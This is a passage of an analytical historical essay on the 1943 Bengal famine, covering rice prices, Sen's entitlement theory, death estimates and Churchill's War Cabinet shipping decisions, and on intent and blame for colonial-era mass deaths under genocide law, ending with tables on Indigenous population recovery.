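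The Famine Inquiry Commission thought the rice purchases were too small to cause scarcity, although they probably encouraged farmers to hold on to their grain. It could not estimate how much rice could not be moved for lack of boats.

War spending also raised prices. Britain had agreed to repay India for much of this spending, but it credited the money to an account in London, and the Indian authorities paid suppliers and workers with newly printed rupees. The amount of paper money roughly tripled between 1939 and the start of 1943.

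Between March and July 1942, Bengal and several other provinces banned the export of rice without a permit. Under a plan drawn up in Delhi later that year, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India over twelve months. It received 44,000 tons in the first seven, according to Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). In June 1943 a maund of rice (about 82 pounds, or 37 kilograms) cost 30.5 rupees in one Bengal market and 6.25 rupees in Larkana, in Sind.

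On 16 October 1942 a cyclone and three tidal waves struck western Bengal while the main winter crop was in flower. A fungal disease then spread through the rice. The winter harvest usually fed the province for about 38 weeks, but the Commission estimated that this one would last only 29. Officials withheld details of the cyclone damage until January, partly because they might have helped the Japanese.

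Calcutta's factories made more than half of India's war supplies, and the government gave the city's workers priority for food. One employers' scheme supplied about a million people with subsidized food. Employers could recover much of the cost through lower taxes on their profits, so they could outbid villagers for rice. After Japanese air raids in December 1942, many grain shops closed and the government seized merchants' stocks in the city. The government had also tried to cap prices, but rice disappeared from the market. It abandoned price control on 11 March 1943, and by mid-May the wholesale price of rice had doubled.

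### A famine that nobody declared

District officers reported distress from early 1943, and by late May people were starving in Chittagong, near the Burmese border. But the food minister, Huseyn Suhrawardy, was telling the public that Bengal had enough rice. Ó Gráda notes that Delhi and London had pressed him to say this.

The Bengal government never declared a famine. Until June, a declaration would have contradicted its campaign to calm the public. Later, the government argued that the Famine Code did not fit the situation, because merchants could not supply enough rice and handing out wages and loans would only raise its price. The Commission agreed that normal relief had become very difficult, but thought a declaration would have put one person in charge of relief much sooner. On 20 August the government ordered its districts to organize relief, and on 26 September it appointed a relief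 commissioner. The Commission thought both steps came at least three months late.

By October at least 100,000 destitute people had come to Calcutta. Food from other provinces was piling up there, some of it in the open at the botanical gardens, because the government had not organized transport to the districts. The government received 206,000 tons in the city during 1943 and kept 141,000 for Calcutta and its suburbs. Three of the Commission's five members doubted that sending more to the villages would have helped much, since the city would have bought more rice from the countryside to replace it. The other two replied that large employers already had several weeks' stocks. Rationing would have prevented the city from buying more, but it did not begin there until 31 January 1944.

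Field Marshal Lord Wavell became viceroy in October 1943 and visited Bengal that month. He brought in the army, which had the lorries and trained staff to move food to the districts. A very good winter harvest followed in December. The Commission believed that considerably fewer people would have died if the army had come two months earlier.

### Sen's theory of entitlement

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, used Bengal as his main example against the view that famines result from a fall in the total food supply, which he called food availability decline. He looked instead at how much food each person could obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as a right. He called this the person's entitlement, which can collapse even if the food supply hardly changes.

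Suppose a farm labourer earns half a rupee a day and his family needs four pounds of rice. The table shows how much rice his wage would buy at Calcutta's wholesale prices if his pay never changed.

| Date | Price of rice (rupees per maund) | Rice bought with a day's wage (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | 5.63 | 7.3 |
| January 1943 | 12.50 | 3.3 |
| 3 March 1943 | 15.00 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 1943 | 30.63 | 1.3 |

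At first a labourer's family spends a little over half the wage on rice. A year later the whole wage is too little to feed them, and by May 1943 it buys a third of what they need. At these prices the labourer would go hungry whether the harvest had been good or bad.

Amartya Sen found that real farm wages were falling in November 1942, when rice cost more than twice as much as in December 1941. Fishermen without boats could not earn money to buy rice, and village barbers lost customers who now spent all their money on food. Sharecroppers paid in rice and Calcutta workers with subsidized rations were better protected. This fits the Famine Inquiry Commission's finding that only the rural poor starved.

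Sen blamed war spending, panic and speculation for the price rise. He estimated that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

### Was there enough rice?

The economist Peter Bowbrick rejects this explanation in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*. He doubts that good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could have raised the price of grain for 50 million people. He also finds that the cost of living rose at much the same rate in Bengal as elsewhere in India until the cyclone struck and trade between provinces stopped. This second point is a good objection to treating war spending as the main cause.

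The comparison with 1941 is also weaker than it looks because, according to the Commission, Bengal began that year with considerably more rice in store than it had in January 1943. It had since used up much of that reserve because of the poor harvest of 1940–41.

The historian Mark Tauger disputed the harvest figures. Officials had estimated the area under rice and judged by eye how the crop compared with a normal one. Tauger pointed to measurements from two rice research stations, where the yields of many varieties were far lower in 1942 than in 1941. If yields fell as much in farmers' fields, the official estimates were much too high. But both stations were in western Bengal, where the fungal disease did most of its damage.

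| Source | Estimated shortage for 1943 | Share of a year's needs |
|---|---|---|
| Famine Inquiry Commission | 3 weeks' supply | 6% |
| A leading merchant and politician | about 1 million tons | 11% |
| Bengal's agriculture minister, February 1943 | 2.4 million tons | 26% |

The minister's figure compares the harvest with the province's needs and leaves out rice already in store, so it probably exaggerates the shortage. The size of the shortage matters because even a normal crop, by Ó Gráda's calculation, provided less than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man. If everyone had shared a 6 per cent shortage equally, most people could have survived it. A 26 per cent shortage would have reduced the ration to under 1,500 calories, and many people would have died even with equal sharing. The existing harvest figures are too poor to settle whether Bengal could have saved itself by distributing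 its own rice fairly.

However, a provincial total cannot show who went without. The Commission gives the example of a province where half the people grow their own rice and keep a full year's supply, so a three-week shortage across the province becomes a six-week shortage for the other half.

Ó Gráda thinks the food shortage was real, though nobody can measure it accurately, but that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime. He finds little evidence of large speculative hoards. In June 1943 the government sent 30,000 temporary workers to look for rice in the countryside. They found about 300,000 tons, less than two weeks' supply for the province, and officials considered almost none of it surplus. A search of Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in August found practically no illegal hoards. Rice prices also fell less after the next harvest than they should have if merchants had been holding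 back large stocks.

These searches are good evidence against huge secret warehouses, but weaker evidence against ordinary farmers holding back rice as a precaution. Millions of families each keeping an extra sack could have taken a lot of rice off the market without breaking the law.

The pattern of deaths gives Sen's explanation some support. The harvest failed worst in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east. Ó Gráda found that the fall in a district's farm output did not help to predict its death rate. Eastern districts normally imported rice, and in parts of them the black-market price reached 80 rupees a maund. A real shortage combined with broken transport could have produced the same pattern, so the two explanations do not really conflict in this case. The drought reconstruction described in the previous section did not link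 this famine to dry soil, but its method could not detect a cyclone or a fungus.

In *The Bengal Famine*, Bowbrick criticizes the official policy of denying a real shortage. Officials who believed that Bengal had plenty of rice spent months looking for hoarders when they should have been demanding imports. Sen's theory need not lead to that mistake, because imports also lower the price of rice, which restores labourers' ability to buy it.

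### Hunger first, then epidemics

The Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths. It began with 688,846 registered deaths above normal in 1943 and raised this to about a million to allow for unrecorded deaths. As in the 1870s, some villages had lost the watchmen who reported deaths. The Commission then added the registered excess of 422,371 for the first half of 1944 and rounded up.

The Famine Inquiry Commission's estimate of about 1.5 million deaths is probably too low, since the count stops in June 1944. Wallace Aykroyd, the member mainly responsible for the estimate, later wrote that it took too little account of people who died on the roads. The historian Paul Greenough put the toll at 3.5 to 3.8 million. Amartya Sen estimated about 3 million, which Dyson and Maharatna revised to around 2.1 million using records for the whole province. Theirs is the best supported figure.

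In the first months many people died of starvation, often with uncontrollable diarrhoea. Epidemics then became the main cause of death. Cholera deaths peaked in October and November 1943, and malaria deaths in December, just as the new rice was coming in. Registered deaths in the first half of 1944 were still 76 per cent above normal.

Malaria killed more people than any other disease. Refugees from Burma had brought a virulent form of it, and the Japanese conquest of Java had cut off most of the world's quinine, the main treatment. Doctors in Calcutta noticed that starving patients often developed malaria after a few days of proper food. The Commission suggested that the parasite had been unable to multiply in a starved body, or that the patient had been too weak to produce a fever. By the winter, starving people needed treatment for malaria as well as food.

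### The War Cabinet and the grain ships

Officials in Delhi warned London of a coming food crisis in December 1942. In January Winston Churchill, the prime minister, cut merchant sailings to the Indian Ocean by more than half, mainly to rebuild stocks in Britain. Over the next six months Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, and Lord Linlithgow, the viceroy, blamed India's food problems on hoarding.

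In July Linlithgow changed his mind and asked for about 500,000 tons of grain, some of it for the army and other provinces. If all of it had gone to Bengal, it would have been enough to give six million people, the number the Commission considered seriously affected, a pound each a day for six months.

On 31 July the War Cabinet offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Ceylon for further instructions. Ministers argued that India's problem was hoarding and that imports would not solve it. Open's *Churchill's Bengal Famine* describes a discussion in which Lord Leathers, the minister of war transport, wanted to put Ceylon first. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell proposed to "bluff Indian hoarders" by announcing large imports. Churchill thought that at least essential war workers should have food.

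Amery tried again in September. Leathers replied that he did not have enough ships even for the military operations already planned. General Claude Auchinleck, who commanded the forces in India, told London that food was at least as important as munitions. On 24 September the War Cabinet decided that it could not divert ships to bring grain before India's next harvest. Amery made a last appeal on 10 November, and Churchill began his answer with a remark about Indians "breeding like rabbits". That month Churchill also declined Canada's offer of 100,000 tons of wheat, saying that Australian wheat would arrive sooner.

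The British government sent more grain in 1944. In April, Churchill told President Roosevelt that he had arranged for 350,000 tons of Australian wheat to reach India in the first nine months of the year. He asked for American ships to carry more, but Roosevelt refused.

Madhusree Mukerjee's book *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) treats these decisions as a main cause of the deaths. Global Issues' *Churchill Denied Relief to Bengal Famine Victims, Book Says* (2010) reports her argument that London turned down relief even when people were plainly dying of hunger. She emphasizes that Britain was then building up its own food reserves, and thinks Churchill's contempt for Indians affected his choices. Open's *In Memory of the Three Million* also stresses that London controlled the allocation of global shipping.

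Churchill's defenders put more weight on the war than his critics do. The International Churchill Society (2021) complains that these critics leave out the Japanese attacks on India. *Stop Blaming Churchill* (james1940) argues that the official histories of wartime shipping suggest a larger relief effort was impossible. *Churchill and the Bengal Famine* (Plaut, 2020) finds little evidence that Churchill's opinions of Indians influenced War Cabinet policy.

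Both sides rely heavily on Cabinet papers published in 1973 and Amery's diaries, which followed in 1988. More recent work has taken up other questions. For example, Gupta (2025) blames "catastrophic colonial mismanagement" in *The 1943 Bengal Famine* but mainly examines how poets and artists recorded the hunger.

Ships were scarce, but Auchinleck's letter is hard to reconcile with the claim that military need left no choice, since he was responsible for the armies in India and still wanted grain. The belief in hoarding was a poor excuse by the end of September, because on 7 September Linlithgow had sent Amery a report that the searches in Bengal had found very little. Ó Gráda concludes that ministers lacked the political will to take food and ships from the war effort, and that Churchill's lack of sympathy for India mattered. That seems fair, although nobody can separate Churchill's prejudice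 from his military priorities with much confidence.

The number of lives the ships would have saved is harder to estimate. Grain approved at the end of July could hardly have reached Calcutta before September, when food was already piling up there for lack of transport. A firm promise of large imports might have helped sooner by lowering food prices.

### In what sense the deaths were a by-product

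Japan invaded Burma to cut China's supply road and to gain oil and rice. British commanders removed the boats to hinder a Japanese landing, and officials fed Calcutta first to keep its factories running. Ministers in London wanted ships for military campaigns and for supplies to Britain. None of these aims required Bengali villagers to die, and in that sense the famine was a by-product of a war between two empires.

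The people who made these decisions knew more in 1943 than in 1942. In May 1942 nobody could have predicted the cyclone. But in January 1943, after the harvest had failed, Linlithgow told Amery that he had asked Bengal's chief minister for more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". By September, people were already dying in large numbers when the War Cabinet made its decisions. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right, from the point of view of the war, to consider the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious than that of "sturdy Greeks". At the time, Britain was letting relief grain through its blockade of occupied Greece.

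The historian Janam Mukherjee, whose study Newsinger reviews in *The Famished Raj*, describes "structures of influence and indifference" that ran from London down to Bengal. The Commission similarly criticized Bengalis who lived in plenty and took little notice of the starving. It also found that traders had made enormous profits from the shortage, so private gain as well as the war contributed to the deaths.

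## Intent, foreseeability and blame across the cases

In December 1948, five years after the worst months of the Bengal famine, the United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention. Under this treaty, a mass death counts as genocide only if its perpetrators acted with "intent to destroy" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, wholly or partly, "as such". A government could therefore let millions of people starve without committing genocide, so long as it did not intend to destroy them as a group.

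The Genocide Convention does not apply to acts committed before 1948, so no court will try the colonial cases under it. Historians use it as a standard for judging those cases, but they disagree about whether intent is the right criterion.

### What the law requires

The Convention lists five acts that amount to genocide when the perpetrator has this intent: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, preventing births, taking a group's children by force, and inflicting "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". The clause on conditions of life matters most for colonial history because it covers death by hunger, exposure or overwork. In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda read it as covering slow methods intended to physically destroy a group. A deadly reservation or labour camp therefore meets the definition only if someone made it deadly in order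 to destroy the people in it.

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, used it to mean destroying the "national pattern" of an oppressed people and imposing the oppressor's own. Mass killing was one method, and others included abolishing a people's courts and restricting its language. The states that drafted the Genocide Convention left out most of this cultural destruction. Some historians who call colonization genocide are using Lemkin's broader meaning, so their disagreement with other historians is partly about how to define the word.

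The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), the treaty that created the court, repeats the Convention's definition. Under Article 30, which applies to the court's crimes generally, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A man who bombs an airliner to claim the insurance on its cargo, with no wish for the passengers to die, still intends their deaths in this sense if he knows they will almost certainly die. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Off (2023), in *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law*, points out that it departs from ordinary speech, in which people intend only what they want.

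Article 30 applies unless another rule provides otherwise, and the definition of genocide sets its own intent requirement. The legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt argued in 1999 that this requirement should be met when someone attacks members of a group knowing that the campaign will destroy it, but courts have mostly required that the attacker's purpose be to destroy the group.

Extermination, a crime against humanity under the same treaty, fits famine somewhat better. It includes depriving people of food and medicine, and the victims need not belong to any particular kind of group. But the deprivation must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and be calculated to destroy part of a population. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, notes that Article 30 does not include recklessness or gross negligence. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the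 Rome Statute*, contrasts a 2007 ruling by the court that extended intent to a concept close to recklessness with a 2008 ruling in which the same chamber avoided relying on it. The appeal judges settled the question in 2014 by requiring virtual certainty.

Most epidemic deaths fall well outside these definitions. The sailors who took smallpox to the Americas did not know what it would do there. Edgar Layard knew that HMS Dido had brought measles to Fiji, but he was taking a risk and did not want to destroy the Fijians. Richard Temple and Lord Lytton come closer, because they must have been nearly certain that some people would die on the reduced ration of 1877. That would be oblique intent towards those deaths, but nothing suggests that they wanted to destroy the peoples of southern India.

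The militia campaigns in California are the clearest candidates for genocide among these cases. In 1851 the state's governor, Peter Burnett, told legislators to expect a war of extermination "until the Indian race becomes extinct". The withholding of rations on the Canadian prairie is harder to classify, because a prosecutor would have to prove that officials wanted the Cree to die out, not just to move onto reserves.

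Whether a case counts as genocide can also depend on how one defines the group. Moses (2000) notes in *An antipodean genocide?* that in 1788 Aboriginal Australians belonged to some 300 to 500 separate peoples. If settlers or officials deliberately wiped out one of these peoples, that was genocide, even though nobody planned to kill everyone on the continent. On this reading, Moses writes, Australia had "many genocides, perhaps more than any other country".

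### Tragedy, crime or social order

The political scientist Guenter Lewy argues in History News Network's *Were American Indians the Victims of Genocide?* that the fate of the American Indians was a tragedy, not a crime. He attributes 75 to 90 per cent of their deaths to disease. He writes that Europeans brought the diseases inadvertently and cannot be blamed for lacking medical knowledge that came centuries later.

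In *American Holocaust* (1992), the historian David Stannard refuses to separate disease from killing. He thinks each made people more vulnerable to the other. Historians count Jews who died of hunger and disease in the Nazi ghettos as victims of the Holocaust, and Stannard would count Indians who died of disease under colonial rule the same way. He calls the Franciscan missions of California "furnaces of death". Lewy replies that the Nazis meant the people in the ghettos to die, while the missionaries wanted their converts to live, even though they kept them in cramped, dirty quarters and often fed them badly.

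Stannard is largely right about causes. On Hispaniola and among the Jemez, colonial rule helped to make disease deadly or to prevent recovery. Lewy is right that deaths with similar causes can have very different purposes behind them, but his argument moves too quickly from the innocent arrival of the germs to the conduct of colonists afterwards. Colonists could see without modern medicine that underfed men would die digging gold for ten months a year. In December 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos told the colonists of Hispaniola from the pulpit that they were in mortal sin for killing Taíno in this way. The mine owners do badly on Lewy's proposed test, which is whether people could have acted differently, given their circumstances and the moral standards of their day.

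In *Yes, Native Americans Were the Victims of Genocide* (History News Network, 2015), the historian Roxanne Dunbar-Ortiz takes the opposite view from Lewy, arguing that the United States aimed to end the existence of Native nations as peoples. This aim fits Lemkin's idea of genocide more closely than the Convention's, since a government can break up a nation and leave its members alive.

In a 1987 essay, the Australian historian Tony Barta questioned the search for a genocidal plan. He argued that once settlers had taken the land, Aboriginal people were bound to die in great numbers whatever anyone intended. He called this "a relationship of genocide". *Political economy of genocide in Australia* quotes the passage and describes his view as a distinct minority opinion.

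Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, likewise finds a "logic of elimination" in colonies where newcomers come to stay and want the land for themselves. Wolfe distinguishes elimination from genocide because settlers can eliminate a people by killing them, removing them or absorbing them into settler society. *A Structure, Not an Event*, which takes its title from his description of invasion, objects that scholars often cite him without engaging with Indigenous peoples themselves.

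This theory describes Victoria well, where graziers needed pasture and had little use for the people living on it, and most of the deaths followed from that. It explains Hispaniola less well, because the Spaniards there depended on Taíno workers and destroyed them anyway. In India the British wanted revenue and trade, and had no settlers waiting to occupy the Deccan. A social order can clearly kill people without anyone planning it, but the desire for land is only one way this happens.

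Moses objects that Barta avoids the problem of intent. Barta himself admitted that if nobody has to intend anything, nobody may be responsible. Moses instead traces how intent developed. Arthur Phillip, the first governor at Sydney, had instructions to live in kindness with Aboriginal people. In 1822 Britain cut the duty on Australian wool to a sixth of the duty on German wool, which encouraged very large sheep runs. Settlers pushed further inland, Aboriginal people resisted, and colonists demanded that governments crush them. Moses argues that in some places settlers and officials then consciously chose extermination, which had not been their purpose when they arrived.

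The historian Jeffrey Ostler finds a similarly uneven pattern in the United States. Stone (2021), in *Historian Examines Native American Genocide, its Legacy, and Survivors*, quotes his conclusion that the wars against Native nations were "genocidal war". According to Ostler's book *Surviving Genocide* (2019), federal officials generally preferred to obtain land by treaty, but they threatened to destroy nations that refused. How often they carried out the threat depended on the place, the decade and how strongly people resisted.

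Ostler also gives weight to what officials learned from experience. Many Choctaw died of cold and cholera when the government moved them west in the early 1830s. It still removed the Cherokee by force in 1838, and thousands of them died too. The government's aim was to take the land rather than to kill the people on it, but by 1838 it could hardly claim that the deaths were unexpected.

### The Fort Pitt blankets

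In 1763, during an Indian uprising against British garrisons, smallpox broke out inside Fort Pitt, in present-day Pittsburgh. Around 24 June, two Delaware envoys came to the fort to talk. The British gave them blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital, and the trader William Trent wrote in his journal, "I hope it will have the desired effect." The fort's commander later certified a bill for replacing the items.

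Sir Jeffrey Amherst, the British commander-in-chief in North America, urged Colonel Henry Bouquet to use blankets to infect Indians and to try any other method that might "extirpate this execrable race". Lewy describes this letter before the gift of blankets, but Amherst wrote it in July, after the people at the fort had already acted without waiting for him.

Their purpose is clear, but it is uncertain what effect they had. Smallpox was already present among the tribes of Ohio, and the historian Philip Ranlet notes that the envoys were apparently still healthy weeks later. Gershom Hicks, who had been living among the Indians, reported in 1764 that smallpox had killed 30 or 40 Mingo, about as many Delaware and some Shawnee since the previous spring. Lewy writes that hundreds died.

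If the blankets killed 1,000 people, a generous assumption, those deaths would equal about 0.04 per cent of the decline in the Indigenous population of what are now the United States and Canada. This calculation uses the lowest of the recent estimates, in which the population fell from 2.8 million in 1492 to perhaps 400,000 in 1900. Lewy knows of no other documented case of such an attack in North America. Others may have gone unrecorded, but it would take about 240 attacks of that size to account for a tenth of the decline.

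The writer Ward Churchill alleges that the US Army gave blankets infected with smallpox to the Mandan of the upper Missouri in 1837. Lewy shows that the sources behind this claim instead attribute the outbreak to infected passengers on a steamboat. He also cites the federal vaccination programme, which began under President Jefferson in 1801, as evidence against any plan to spread the disease.

The vaccination programme is evidence against a deliberate plan, but it also made smallpox deaths easier to prevent. When Congress funded more vaccination in 1832, Secretary of War Lewis Cass advised against sending a surgeon up the Missouri beyond the Arikara. The Mandan lived further upriver, and fewer than 200 of them survived the epidemic five years later. Nobody seems to have infected them on purpose, but the government had chosen not to take them a vaccine that had existed for forty years.

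### Side effects, risks and precautions

Since so few of the deaths meet the legal definition of genocide, most of the blame has to rest on something other than an intent to destroy. The usual version of the doctrine of double effect permits a harmful act in pursuit of something good if the act is permissible in itself, the harm is neither the aim nor the means, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people must try to reduce the harm, even at some loss to themselves.

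Removing the boats from the Bengal delta in 1942 could pass the first parts of this test, because hindering a Japanese landing did not require fishermen to go hungry. It met Walzer's condition less well, because compensation did not give the fishermen another way to earn a living.

John A. Macdonald's government fails the test more plainly, because it used hunger to make the Cree move. Its policy required them to be hungry, though not to die. Lytton's policy in Madras was similar in that high prices were supposed to make people eat less. The deaths were a side effect in both cases, but both policies relied on the hunger that caused them.

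Layard's conduct is closer to recklessness if he understood what measles could do to the Fijians, and closer to negligence if he did not. Captain Atkinson at Apia was probably negligent.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Even if Atkinson had seen only one chance in a thousand that the Talune carried an infection capable of killing a fifth of Western Samoa's 38,000 people, the expected loss would have been about eight lives, while checking the passengers' temperatures would have taken an hour.

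The formula works only if the person using it gives every life full weight. An indifferent official in effect multiplies the expected deaths by a number close to zero, so almost no precaution seems worth taking. Leo Amery's diary entry comparing starving Bengalis with Greeks is a rare written example of someone giving the lives of two peoples different weights.

### Social murder and structural injustice

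In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels used the term "social murder" for deaths among the poor in industrial cities. He argued that society, by which he meant the class that held power, placed workers in conditions where they were bound to die early, knew this, and let the conditions continue. The term applied even if no individual employer wanted anyone to die.

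On Engels's account, the most damaging fact about Madras in 1877 is that W. R. Cornish had told the government the ration was too small. The theory fits the Canadian prairie for the same reason. It does not fit the first epidemics in the Americas, because the colonists did not know that contact would kill people. The theory also treats a ruling class as one person, although those who know about the danger may have no power to remove it. Cornish could only protest, and General Auchinleck could not send grain ships to Bengal himself.

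The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harm that nobody in particular has chosen. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines a single mother about to become homeless because she cannot find an affordable flat within reach of her job, though her landlord and employer have broken no rules. Young calls this structural injustice. She thinks the people whose ordinary actions help produce it are not guilty of a crime but share a responsibility to change it, and that this responsibility is greater for people with more power or more to gain.

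The trade in bison hides is a good example. An English factory owner who bought leather belts in 1875 had probably never heard of the Blackfeet, so blaming him for deaths in Montana seems excessive. But tanners, merchants and the governments that regulated trade could have acted together, for instance by supporting a tax on the hides. Young did not mean her theory to excuse deliberate policies, so it fits the ration cuts in Madras much less well.

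The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that if someone has a duty to act this year and does nothing, that person is to blame next year for having failed. Her objection matters in the longer cases. A squatter in Victoria might not have known in his first season that sheep would destroy the murnong, but a few years later he could see it happening.

### Wanting deaths and accepting them

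An official who foresees deaths and accepts them is arguably as much to blame as one who wants them, because the victims die either way and both officials had the same chance to save them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that, for moral purposes, people should count as intending every consequence they foresee as certain or probable.

Thomas Nagel gives a reason for distinguishing between aiming at harm and merely accepting it. A person who aims at harm must adjust his actions to bring it about, so if the victims start to recover, he must do more to hurt them. A viceroy who wanted people to starve would have tried to stop merchants from taking rice to Madras and to stop the province from raising Temple's ration, but Lytton did neither. Someone who merely accepts deaths may change course when saving people becomes cheaper, so the difference can affect how many die.

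This defence weakens if the official refuses to save people when it could be done at little expense, such as by handing out food already stored on the Canadian prairie or raising the ration in the Madras camps. Prindle Institute's *The Question of Genocide in Australian History* notes that it is often unclear how to separate causing an outcome from failing to stop activities that lead to it. But a government that sees a policy killing people and renews it each month has done more than fail to help.

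All else being equal, wanting people dead seems worse than accepting their deaths, but all else is rarely equal. A militiaman who wants to kill ten people has a worse motive than an official who accepts a hundred thousand deaths to balance a budget. The militiaman is not necessarily more to blame overall, since the official may have had more time to think, better information and far more power to prevent the deaths.

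### How blame changed as knowledge grew

In most of the cases, people knew little at first about what their actions would do, but they continued long enough to see the effects. Each judgement in the table is based on when the important facts became available. Where several groups were involved, the judgement applies to the conduct that contributed most to the deaths.

| Case | What people knew, and when | Cost of prevention | Who benefited | Between accident and intent |
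|---|---|---|---|---|
| First epidemics in the Americas, from the 1490s | That disease spread, but not how vulnerable whole populations were | Giving up exploration and conquest | Conquerors whose enemies fell ill | Accident, during a deliberate conquest |
| Forced labour on Hispaniola | By about 1510, that the Taíno were dying out | Less gold | Mine owners and the Crown | Recklessness |
| Central Mexico, 1545 and 1576 | After 1520, how deadly epidemics could be, but not how to stop them | Lighter tribute and labour, which would have saved only some people | Colonists who used the labour | Mostly accident, worsened by recklessness |
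| Jemez missions, 1620s to 1680 | Decades of epidemics elsewhere in Spanish America | Leaving people in scattered villages | Missionaries and colonists | Probably negligence |
| Sheep in the Mezquital, sixteenth century | That animals damaged crops, but probably not the long-term erosion | Smaller flocks | Estate owners | Unclear, because the damage itself is disputed |
| Fort Pitt, 1763 | That hospital blankets might spread smallpox | None | The garrison, if it worked | Intent |
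| Victoria, 1835–53 | Within a few years, that food plants and game were disappearing | Less land for sheep | Squatters and British wool mills | Recklessness, with some intentional killing |
| California, 1846–73 | That militias were hunting Indians | Enforcing the law | Miners and ranchers | Intent for the killings |
| Fiji, 1875 | Before landing, that measles was aboard | A period of quarantine | Almost nobody | Negligence or recklessness |
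| US bison hunt, 1871–83 | By 1872, that the herds might soon be gone | Taxes or limits on hides | Hide traders, tanners and ranchers | Side effect of trade, which some officials welcomed |
| Canadian rations, early 1880s | By 1882, that people were starving | Handing out available food | The treasury and settlers | Intended hunger, accepted deaths |
| Rinderpest, from the late 1880s | How to control it, since at least 1872 | Checking imported cattle; fences and compensation later | Few at first, then some colonial governments and employers | Negligence |
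| India, 1876–78 | From 1866 and 1874, what relief could do; in 1877, that the ration was too small | About 170 million rupees a year, or much less for better rations alone | The treasury and grain exporters | Foreseen and accepted |
| India, 1896–1900 | From 1883, which warning signs to watch for | Earlier and more generous relief | The treasury | Negligence, and recklessness where officials cut relief |
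| Western Samoa, 1918 | In New Zealand, that influenza was spreading; at Apia, that people aboard were ill | A health check or a few days' wait | Nobody | Negligence |
| Bengal, 1943 | From December 1942, that food was short; by September, that people were dying in large numbers | Ships, grain and army transport in wartime | The war effort and grain traders | Foreseen and accepted by September |

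A single verdict on a whole case can be misleading. In the rinderpest epidemic, the Italian officers who landed cattle at Massawa may not have known that any were infected, but the Cape government had years of warning. In the Bengal famine, ministers in London had a better excuse for cutting sailings to the Indian Ocean in January 1943 than for refusing grain ships that September.

Knowledge also sometimes failed to reach the people who needed it, as at Apia in 1918, or went largely unused, as with the Famine Code in Bengal in 1943. Officials in both places had less excuse than their predecessors because others had already learned from earlier mass deaths.

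## Survival and population recovery

Most of the colonized peoples who suffered these losses still exist, and many are several times as numerous as they were in 1900. Part of the increase came from births outnumbering deaths. The rest came from people changing how they described themselves on census forms and from officials changing the forms, so a group's census count can rise without its population growing.

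### Four recoveries

| Population | Earlier figure | Nadir | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous people of central Mexico | 2.65 million (1568) | about 730,000 (early 1620s) | 3.7 million in all of New Spain (about 1810) |
| Native people of the United States | 2.8–5.7 million, including Canada (1492) | 237,000 (1900) | 343,000 (1950); 3.7 million alone, 9.7 million alone or in combination (2020) |
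| Māori | perhaps 100,000 (1769) | 42,000 (1896) | 99,000 (1945); 887,000 (2023) |
| Native Hawaiians | 130,000 (1832) | under 40,000 (about 1900) | 200,000 alone, 680,000 alone or in combination (2020) |

In central Mexico the decline lasted about a century. Cook and Borah based their figure for the 1620s on tribute records. Numbers were rising in most places by the later seventeenth century, although an epidemic in 1736–39 and a famine in 1785–86 set them back. Colonial counts probably understate how many descendants the survivors had, because a villager who moved to a city, spoke Spanish and stopped paying tribute could cease to be classified as "Indian". In Mexico's 2020 census, 23.2 million people aged three and over considered themselves Indigenous, but only 7.4 million spoke an Indigenous language.

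The Māori population fell for more than a century after James Cook's first visit in 1769 because of new diseases, the loss of land and wars fought with imported muskets. The recovery up to the 1960s came mainly from births. Māori women were still having about six children each in the early 1960s, and more of their children were surviving. For most of the twentieth century the official definition required at least half Māori descent, which limited how much the population could grow through people changing how they identified. Since 1986 people have stated their own ethnicity. *Indigenous well-being in four countries* gives a total of 526,200 for 2001, and some of the increase since the 1980s reflects the wider definition.

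Intermarriage had a large effect on Hawaii's population figures. The number of people whom census takers recorded as unmixed Hawaiians kept falling after 1900, to about 24,000 in 1920, while the number of part-Hawaiians more than doubled. The combined total began to rise in the 1910s, although Hawaiians would appear to be dying out if only the unmixed group were counted.

### Births and changed identification in the United States

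The census counted 248,253 American Indians in 1890, and 9,666,058 people reported being American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, in 2020 (Census Bureau, 2021). That is a 39-fold increase, but the two figures measure different things. In 1890 census takers decided who was an Indian, usually by appearance, local reputation or where the person lived. By 1970 most people filled in their own forms, and nobody had to prove descent or tribal membership.

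The demographer Jeffrey Passel (1996), in *The Growing American Indian Population, 1960–1990*, separated the growth due to births and deaths from the rest of the growth in the count. Without migration, a population can change only through births and deaths, so he added thirty years of births to the 1960 count, subtracted the deaths and compared the result with the 1990 count.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
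| Counted in 1960 | 551,700 |
| Births, 1960–1990 | + 948,700 |
| Deaths, 1960–1990 | − 186,500 |
| Expected in 1990 | 1,313,900 |
| Counted in 1990 | 1,959,200 |
| Unexplained | about 645,000 |

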